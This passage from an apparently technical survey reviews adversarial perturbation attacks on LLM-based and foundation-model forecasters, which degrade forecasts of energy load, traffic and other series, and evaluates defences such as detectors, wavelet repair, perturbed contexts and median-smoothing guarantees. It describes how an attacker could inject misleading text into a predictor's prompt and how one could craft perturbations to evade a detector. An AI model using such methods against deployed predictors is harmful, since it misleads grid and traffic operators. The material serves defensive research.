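| ETTh1 | 8% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Electricity use | 13% | 13% | 16% | 28% | 4% |
| Road traffic | 9% | 5% | 15% | 10% | 2% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 15% on ETTh1, because DGA was free to choose a different perturbation for every forecast. GPT-4's figure is larger despite a much weaker attack and a nominally smaller budget. The PGD figures are especially low because *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* applied the restriction by randomly picking one of the conflicting changes for each reading, which breaks up the coordination that makes PGD effective. On road traffic, PGD slightly improved SegRNN's forecasts.

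MI-TGAM has an advantage over a real attacker because it uses future data. When a new reading arrives, only one of the 96 forecasts that will use it can be computed, because the others depend on later readings. The loss also uses the true future values. The attack therefore needs a stored dataset, and someone tampering with a live meter would have to guess much of this data.

An attacker is also less likely to have the weights of a conventional predictor, because companies often train these models privately. In the transfer tests, which match that situation, perturbations computed with MI-TGAM on one of the four models raised the MAE of the other three by an average of 5% on ETTh1, 7% on electricity use and 3% on road traffic. The weights of Llama 2 and Mistral are public, so a service built on either would be easier to attack even if both kinds of predictor were equally sensitive to perturbations.

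### Six time-series foundation models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six time-series foundation models, none of them a language model, on eight datasets. They measured untargeted attacks by relative error deviation, which is the increase in error relative to the error on clean (unperturbed) input. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The printed procedure compares the attacked forecast with the clean one, which would make the clean error zero. However, one published score is negative, which is possible only if the errors are measured against the true values.

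The table shows the growth averaged over the eight datasets. Each result is an average over 16 budgets, in which the attacker could change between a quarter and all of the 128 readings. The dashes mark the two models whose binning blocks the gradient that PGD needs.

| Model | PGD (weights) | SimBA (queries only) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 3,305% | 224% |
| Moirai | 92% | 40% |
| UniTS | 47% | 7% |
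| TimeMoE | 31% | 77% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 135% |
| Chronos | – | 43% |

TimesFM lost the most accuracy. On electricity data, PGD raised its error from 27% of the average load to more than seven times the average load. Moirai, UniTS and TimeMoE had nearly the same clean error, but under attack their errors rose only to 33–35% of the average load. An operator would immediately reject a forecast that was wrong by seven times the average load, so the other models' smaller errors could be more dangerous in practice.

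The growth for TimesFM is also about twenty times what Ma and colleagues measured when they used PGD on the same family of models with electricity data. Their attack pushed forecasts toward 0, which probably limited the damage, while an untargeted attack has no such limit. They also used a newer version of the model, with 500 million parameters instead of 200 million. Zhang and colleagues found the 500-million version less vulnerable, though they think this is because its clean forecasts were worse. The budgets also differed.

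Those budgets are hard to interpret because the formula multiplies a number between 0.25 and 1 by the variance of the input, which is in squared units. Suppose a load has a standard deviation of 5 MW. Its variance is 25, so the smallest budget allows changes of 6.25 MW, or 1.25 standard deviations. If the operator records the same load in gigawatts, the smallest budget allows only 0.00125 standard deviations. If the software first rescales every series to a standard deviation of 1, this problem disappears, and the budgets run from a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one, which is large for an attack meant to be subtle. All six models faced the same budgets, so the comparison among them still holds, but these percentages can't be fairly compared with the DGA results. The comparison of attack methods also has no random-noise control.

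UniTS had almost the same clean error as TimesFM on most of the datasets, including electricity, weather and US births, yet its error grew far less under both attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UniTS benefits from pretraining on several kinds of task, but they don't test this by training a version without multi-task pretraining.

Larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but size made no consistent difference under SimBA. Extending the input from 128 to 512 readings improved clean accuracy, but it increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold when the attacker could change half the readings. The number of altered readings rose only fourfold, so the models also became more sensitive in some other way. Short forecasts were usually more vulnerable than long ones.

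Targeted attacks worked well when the target changed the whole forecast. For these, the measure gives the share of the distance to the target that the attack covers:

$$\text{RED}=\frac{E_{\text{clean}}-E_{\text{attacked}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $E$ is the distance between a forecast and the target. A score of 1 means the attack reached the target, and a negative score means the forecast ended up further from it. PGD attacks on TimesFM scored 0.78 for a slow upward drift, 0.70 for halving the forecast and 0.58 for flipping its sign. SimBA, which only queries the model, also did serious damage, scoring 0.61 for halving TimesFM's forecast and 0.69 for halving TabPFN-TS's.

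Attacks that tried to shift only part of the forecast mostly failed. When the target differed from the clean forecast only in the last quarter, the score was 0.29 for TimesFM with PGD and −6.2 for UniTS. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models smooth their forecasts over time, which makes it hard to change one stretch alone. But the measure exaggerates the failure. If the target is 4 MW higher in the last quarter and unchanged elsewhere, the clean forecast is on average only 1 MW away from it. An attack that raises the last quarter by the full 4 MW but also moves the rest by 2 MW ends up 1.5 MW away on average and scores −0.5, even though it would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to ruin the last quarter.

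The study included no conventional predictors and no language models, so it can't show whether foundation models are more fragile than either. Ma and colleagues come closer to such a comparison because they ran DGA on two foundation models and on Time-LLM, which contains a language model.

| MAE, clean → attacked (growth) | TimeGPT | TimesFM | Time-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature (ETTh2) | 0.269 → 0.345 (28%) | 0.245 → 0.324 (32%) | 0.257 → 0.368 (43%) |
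| Northern Illinois electricity use | 0.282 → 0.448 (59%) | 0.257 → 0.425 (65%) | 0.480 → 0.555 (16%) |
| Romanian electricity use | 0.154 → 0.423 (175%) | 0.208 → 0.397 (91%) | 0.403 → 0.534 (33%) |

Time-LLM's error grew by the smallest percentage of the three models on both electricity datasets, but its absolute error was the highest on those two datasets before the attack and on all three datasets after it. The models also read inputs of different lengths and forecast between 24 and 48 hours ahead, which could account for some of the differences. TimeGPT's error grew by 28% on ETTh2, more than five times the growth Liu and colleagues found for the same model and dataset, probably because Ma and colleagues allowed larger changes to the input.

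### Text as a second way in

Comparing error growth leaves out attacks that only a language model makes possible. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*, argue that LLM-based predictors differ in kind from earlier neural networks, mainly because a prompt accepts text. An attacker could send a misleading description of the road through a message from another vehicle or a roadside unit, without altering any sensor reading. A conventional predictor with fixed numeric inputs cannot take such a description as input.

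The strength of this argument depends on how the developer builds the prompt. LLMTime's prompt consists of digits and commas, so software that checks each reading before writing it into the prompt can reject anything else. The danger is greater when the prompt includes free text from outside, such as an operator's notes, a weather bulletin or the names of variables. The renaming experiment by Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, which changed GPT-4o-mini's error by up to 82% without changing a number, suggests that even ordinary wording can affect accuracy.

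Yang and colleagues also point out that an LLM predictor combines many clues over a longer period, which gives an attacker more places to insert false ones. They add that it often fails by choosing the wrong manoeuvre, such as a lane change that never happens. The predicted path may still be smooth and physically possible, so a check for impossible speeds or positions would not catch the error. Wang and Liu's attack on vehicle trajectories fits this description, since most of the added error was sideways. But conventional trajectory predictors can also pick the wrong manoeuvre, so this is a weaker reason to treat language models separately. The commentary reports no experiments, and none of its points shows that a language model is more sensitive to a small change in a number.

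### Which generation of models the figures describe

The language models in the DGA comparison date from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral) and are several generations older than those in use in late 2026. The tests on tables and energy data are more recent, but most of the models in them are foundation models that take numbers directly. The figures for LLM predictors are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a current general-purpose model would lose.

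Newer models might do better because they handle numbers more reliably. In the test-tube experiment described earlier, GPT-4o almost never mistook a number that looked similar for one that was close in value, while Llama-3.1-8b often did. But better general ability did not bring robustness in the DGA comparison. GPT-4 had the lowest clean error of the four prompted models on every dataset except exchange rates, yet its error grew the most on average under attack. Yang and colleagues also warn that robustness does not necessarily improve with scale, especially against an attacker who adapts the perturbation to the model in use.

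## Detecting perturbed inputs and limiting their effect

An operator can respond to perturbed inputs by checking or cleaning the readings, changing the model, or combining several forecasts. A defence that works well against existing attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the perturbation to get past it. Researchers have rarely tested defences for numeric predictors against adaptive attacks.

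### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma and colleagues built a detector for models that accept inputs of different lengths. Given 480 hourly readings, for example, the detector puts the odd-numbered readings in one series and the even-numbered readings in another, runs the model on each, and computes the correlation between the two forecasts. It can also split the input into three or four series by taking every third or fourth reading, then average the correlations over all pairs.

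With clean data, the shorter series show the same pattern, so their forecasts should agree. An attacker tunes the perturbation to the full series, so Ma and colleagues expect it to affect each shorter series differently. Their detector flags any input for which the correlation between these forecasts falls below a threshold based only on clean data. For TimeGPT on the ETTh2 transformer data, they set the threshold at 0.915, the second-lowest correlation among 66 clean inputs, so the detector wrongly flags one of those inputs.

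The table shows results against DGA, the two-query attack. The first figure in each cell is the share of clean inputs flagged, and the second is the share of attacked inputs missed. TimeGPT's figures are ranges because Ma and colleagues tried three lengths for the shorter series.

| False alarms / missed attacks | ETTh2 | Northern Illinois electricity | Romanian electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 0–4.5% / 0–3.0% | 0.7–5.2% / 0.7–4.5% | 0% / 3.7–7.3% |
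| Time-LLM | 7.2% / 8.7% | 3.5% / 0.9% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| TimesFM | 2.9% / 1.9% | 3.9% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |

The detector also missed at most 1% of the FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks on TimesFM. These are good results, but each test had only about 65 to 135 clean inputs, so a single false alarm can change the false-alarm rate by more than a percentage point.

Even a low false-alarm rate can burden operators. With one forecast an hour, a 3.9% rate produces about one false alarm a day. If an attacker tampers with one input in a thousand, the operator will see about 39 false alarms for every real attack. A stricter threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. For TimesFM on ETTh2, with two shorter series instead of three, it cut missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% but raised false alarms from 1.9% to 5.8%.

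Ma and colleagues list 21 missed attacks. Seven did not increase the mean absolute error, but another tripled it, from 0.406 to 1.245.

The detector needs two to four extra forecasts per input, which would cost two to four cents on TimeGPT. It requires no training and no access to the weights.

The tests did not include random noise as a control. The attacks typically add rough changes that vary from one reading to the next, so the odd and even readings receive different perturbations. Ordinary sensor noise of the same size would also do this, so the detector may be reacting to roughness rather than to the attacker's choice of direction.

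Ma and colleagues describe one of their tests as adaptive, although the sparse attack it used was not designed to fool this detector. The attack changed 40% of the readings, and the detector missed 1.0% of these inputs, compared with 1.9% when an attack changed every reading. The sparse attack makes larger changes to fewer readings, which probably makes the shorter series differ more.

They also argue that an attacker cannot know which shorter series the defender will compare. But four series give only six correlations and 63 ways to choose which of them to average. An attacker who has the weights could run PGD with a loss that rewards both a wrong forecast and agreement between the shorter series, averaged over all the likely choices.

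A smooth perturbation might evade the detector. Correlation ignores level and scale, so forecasts of 50, 52 and 54 MW correlate perfectly with forecasts of 60, 62 and 64 MW. If an attack raised the forecasts from all the shorter series by 10 MW, their correlations would not change and the detector would miss it. Ma and colleagues also measured the numeric distance between forecasts, which worked at least as well in their test. This would catch an attack that shifted the forecasts by different amounts, but it would still miss one that shifted them all equally.

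Updating the threshold as new inputs arrive reduced missed attacks by one to three percentage points in three tests. An attacker could exploit these updates, because slightly perturbed inputs that pass the check would gradually lower the threshold. An attacker could also attack less often. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attack only when the model is sufficiently confident, and report that this was harder to detect than their baseline attack.

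### Repairing the readings

After flagging an input, the operator still needs a forecast. *Detect, Repair and Audit*, by a team that overlaps with Ma and colleagues, therefore combines a detector with a repair step.

Its detector consists of six small models and a coordinator that makes the final decision. Each small model examines one kind of evidence, such as how well the forecaster predicts the later part of the input from the earlier part. Unlike the length-based detector, the small models learn from labelled examples of attacks. The best version, built around Time-LLM, had an F1 score of at least 92 out of 100 against both DGA and GenIAS on all three datasets. Versions built around TimesFM scored about 78 against DGA on two of the datasets. Half of the test inputs were attacked, so a detector that flagged everything would score 67. The training and test examples came from the same two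 attacks, so these scores do not show how the detector would handle a new attack.

The repair uses wavelets to separate the slow trend in a series from four levels of faster detail, and then shrinks the detail. To decide how much to shrink it, the software finds the most similar clean stretch in the same customer's history. If no stretch is similar enough, a safety check cancels the repair and the system uses a simple forecast that carries recent values forward instead.

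The table compares this with simpler filters. Distortion is the squared distance between the input and its clean version, and the third column gives the share of repaired inputs whose forecast error rose by more than 1%.

| Repair | Distortion removed | Forecasts made worse | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savitzky–Golay filter | 31.6% | 12.7% | 0.31 ms |
| Kalman smoother | 35.8% | 10.8% | 0.44 ms |
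| Wavelets, fixed settings | 42.6% | 8.1% | 0.61 ms |
| Wavelets, adjusted to each input | 63.4% | 5.4% | 2.32 ms |
| The same, with the safety check | 61.8% | 2.1% | 2.35 ms |

Detection and repair together took 8 ms on average and at most 14.5 ms, within the work's 16 ms limit for a local control centre. But during rare events, when an operator is likely to need the forecast most, the repair removed only 29.4% of the distortion and made 9.7% of forecasts worse.

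Cleaner readings also do not always lead to a much better forecast. On the Northern Illinois data under DGA, the repair removed 35% of the distortion in the readings. It reduced the squared distance from the clean forecasts by 50% for Time-LLM but only 10% for TimesFM.

*Detect, Repair and Audit* assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its exact settings, but its experiments use DGA and GenIAS unchanged. Its description of the attacker also includes gradual shifts in the readings, which the repair would probably leave in place because it is designed to preserve slow trends.

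### Perturbed rows in training and in the context

Several earlier defences change the model or how it trains: the constant retraining of Port-LLM, early stopping and written reasoning for vehicle trajectories, and adversarial training for in-context regression. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared adversarial training with a defence that does not change the weights. They used TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which predict from labelled rows in the context. All the tasks were binary classification, covering loan decisions, phishing links and the survival of intensive-care patients.

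The adversarial fine-tuning procedure split the rows into a context and a set of queries, perturbed the queries to mislead the model, and updated the weights so that the model still gave the correct answers. It changed the split regularly to keep the model from relying on one particular context.

The alternative, adversarial in-context learning, starts in the same way. It divides the rows into five parts and perturbs one part to mislead a model that sees the other four. It then puts the perturbed rows back into the context with their correct labels, and repeats this for each part. This changes the context but not the model's weights. Every perturbation starts from the original row, so repeated rounds do not push a row beyond the perturbation budget.

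The attack used a version of PGD constrained to produce valid rows, followed by an evolutionary search. The table gives the percentage of positive-class rows that the model still classified correctly.

| Model and task | No defence | Fine-tuning | Perturbed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, loans | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| TabPFNv2, phishing | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| TabPFNv2, intensive care | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
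| TabICL, loans | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| TabICL, phishing | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
| TabICL, intensive care | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

The perturbed context worked much better than fine-tuning and reduced overall accuracy on clean data by at most about two percentage points. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on their context than on their weights when they face a new task. The two defences took similar amounts of computation to prepare, and neither needs extra predictions afterwards.

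This is a harder test than the detectors faced, because the attacker has both the weights and the altered context. The result also depended heavily on the strength of the attack used to prepare the context. When Djilani and colleagues prepared it with only the PGD part of the attack, TabPFNv2 classified 94.7% of phishing links correctly under PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have made the defence look successful. Under the full attack, accuracy on those links was 25.9%, almost the same as with no defence.

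The best conventional networks with adversarial training scored even higher, at about 70% on loans, 92% on phishing and 67% on intensive care. But the measure only counts positive rows, so a network that labels nearly everything positive looks robust. One of the networks labelled nearly every loan negative and scored zero on that dataset even without an attack.

The perturbed context may work less well for regression. Moving a row's inputs while keeping its label teaches the model that small input changes should not affect the output. That is usually right for a yes/no answer, but a regression output should normally change with its inputs. For example, moving each input in the earlier pairs (1, 2), (−1, −2), (2, 4) and (−2, −4) by 0.5 in a random direction lowers the slope of a least-squares line through the origin from 2 to about 1.9 on average. The prediction becomes less sensitive to an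 attack, but also less accurate when there is none.

### Averaging over samples and prompts

Averaging a model's possible answers can reduce the jumps that greedy decoding produces. In the earlier example of two nearly tied answers, the greedy answer moves from 150 to 950, but the mean moves only from 534 to 558.

Averaging can also improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) explains that the mean of the model's output distribution minimises the expected squared error and the median minimises the expected absolute error, while greedy decoding approximates the most likely answer. If the probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 are correct, the mean gives an RMSE of 400 and the greedy answer gives 554. The greedy answer, which is also the median here, has a slightly lower expected absolute error than the mean (384 against 399).

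The median still jumps when the greedy answer does. The mean avoids this jump, but it gives a prediction of 534, a value to which the model assigns very low probability, and rare, huge outliers can still distort it.

*Large Language Model as Meta-Surrogate for Data-Driven Many-Task Optimization* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite, since greedy decoding produced smaller errors in the later digits than random sampling did. However, the paper reports no average over samples, and a single random sample is usually worse than the mean of many.

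The LLM must generate a separate answer for each sample, although all the samples can share the work of reading the prompt. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation. It collects 100 samples per series and trains a small model to predict their mean and median from the LLM's internal vectors. The operator would then need no samples at prediction time. An attacker with the weights would also benefit, because the small model gives them a smooth output to differentiate.

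Averaging several samples from one prompt does not reduce the jumps that rounding causes in the prompt's text. An operator can reduce them by averaging over prompts that round the readings differently. In the LLMTime example, one step in the last digit is 0.53 MW. Suppose the software writes four prompts, and for each one it shifts the readings by a different multiple of a quarter step before rounding, then corrects for the shift afterwards. A reading that rises from 51.67 to 51.68 MW then crosses a rounding boundary in at most one prompt, so the average of its written values rises by at most 0.13 MW. This makes the steps smaller but, as with rounding in general, does not reduce the effect of a large coordinated attack.

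For in-context regression, the operator can average the model's predictions over different orders of the examples. In the earlier experiment, reordering ten examples changed GPT-4o-mini's error by 34%. An average over many orders would depend much less on any one order, but a false example would still appear in every prompt.

Splitting the examples between prompts deals with that problem. Suppose an attacker has changed (1, 2) to (1, 82) in the four pairs above. If each pair goes into its own prompt and the model fits a line through the origin, the four predictions for a query of 1 are 82, 2, 2 and 2. Their mean is 22, but their median is 2. GPT-4o-mini did no better with 500 examples than with 20, so dividing 500 examples into 25 prompts of 20 might reduce accuracy only slightly. The attacker would then have to alter examples in at least 13 of the prompts to control the median.

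No one seems to have published measurements of how much any of these averages helps an LLM predictor under attack. LLMTime already takes the median of about 20 samples by default, but DGA still increased the error of the models that used LLMTime by 12–30% on average. Averaging smooths the last step, which turns probabilities into a number, but an attacker can still change the probabilities.

### A guarantee from median smoothing

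*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that limits how far any attack within a budget can move the prediction. The method runs the model many times on each input, adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ each time, and reports the median output.

The budget $\varepsilon$ now limits the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For any attack smaller than $\varepsilon$, the new median lies between two percentiles of the outputs for the clean input:

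$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$, these are about the 31st and 69th percentiles.

The attack only shifts the centre of the noise, so the noisy inputs before and after the attack overlap heavily, and the probability of any outcome cannot change much. At this ratio, an outcome that had a 69% probability before the attack still has at least a 50% probability afterwards. If 69% of the noisy forecasts were below 53 MW before the attack, at least half still are, so the median cannot exceed 53 MW.

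For the four-reading forecaster, let $\sigma$ be 2 MW and $\varepsilon$ be 1 MW. The noisy forecasts have a mean of 51.8 MW and a standard deviation of 1.72 MW, so the two percentiles are about 50.9 and 52.7 MW. No attack of this size can move the median outside that range, and the best attack on this linear forecaster moves it exactly to the edge.

The guarantee requires no knowledge of the model and holds however irregular the model is. In principle it covers an LLM predictor, as long as the software adds the noise to the readings before rounding them and writing the prompt. The proof concerns only the probability that the output falls below a given value, so random sampling by the model should not invalidate it. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows every detail of the defence but cannot predict the noise.

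If the outputs are split between 150 and 950 with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, an attack within the budget can still move the median from 150 to 950. But the 31st and 69th percentiles are 150 and 950, so the operator can see that the prediction is unreliable. If 80% of the outputs were near 150, both percentiles would be near 150 and no attack within the budget could move the median to 950.

Chiang and colleagues chose the median because the corresponding guarantee for the mean depends on the full range of possible outputs. If a model can output any number from 0 to 999 and its mean output is 500, the guaranteed range for the mean at the same ratio is about 309 to 691, even if nearly all the outputs are close to 500. If the output has no upper limit, their bound for the mean gives no guarantee.

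Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, found a way around this for the mean. They use the variance $C$ of the noisy outputs and the size $G$ of the gradient of their mean, and prove that the mean can move by at most

$$\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2}-1-\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2}+\varepsilon G$$

For a linear forecaster the first term is zero, and the bound is again exact. In predicting how far an image of a digit has been rotated, using the gradient gave a stronger guarantee than an earlier smoothing method. In practice the operator has to estimate $C$ from samples, which could be risky for an LLM predictor because an outlier with a probability of 0.1% has about a 14% chance of never appearing in 2,000 samples, yet could account for most of the variance.

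The Euclidean budget is a serious limitation for long inputs. Changing each of 96 readings by 1 MW gives a perturbation of Euclidean size 9.8 MW. To keep $\varepsilon/\sigma$ at 0.5, the operator would have to add noise with a standard deviation of almost 20 MW to a load of around 50 MW, which would ruin the forecast. With a more tolerable standard deviation of 1 MW, the same ratio covers a change of 0.5 MW to one reading or 0.05 MW to all 96.

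Chiang and colleagues smoothed an object detector, treating the corners of the boxes it draws as numeric outputs. Its average precision on clean images fell from 48.7% to about 32%, even with software that removed most of the noise before detection. The guaranteed precision under attack was about 4%, but an actual attack reduced recall by 1.1%, so the real protection was probably much better than the guarantee.

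They used 2,000 noisy copies of each image. On TimeGPT, that many copies would cost about $20 per forecast. So many are needed because the operator has to estimate the percentiles from a sample and allow for error. To bound the true 31st and 69th percentiles at their confidence level of 99.999%, the operator has to use roughly the 26th and 74th percentiles of 2,000 samples, or the 17th and 83rd of 200. With LLMTime's usual 20 samples, even the smallest and largest outputs would not bound them with that confidence.

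*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies running time as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can suffice with minimal loss. But their result is for classifying outputs, so it may not apply to percentiles of a numeric output.

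Nobody appears to have applied median smoothing to an LLM predictor. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses it for models that score image quality. Median smoothing belongs to a wider family of methods, called randomised smoothing, that average over noisy inputs. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) adapted randomised smoothing to conventional forecasters of a single series, and Liu, Park and colleagues extended it to several related series. For language models, *CluCERT* (2025) guarantees that a class label stays the same when an attacker replaces some of the words, but this does not limit how far a predicted number can move.
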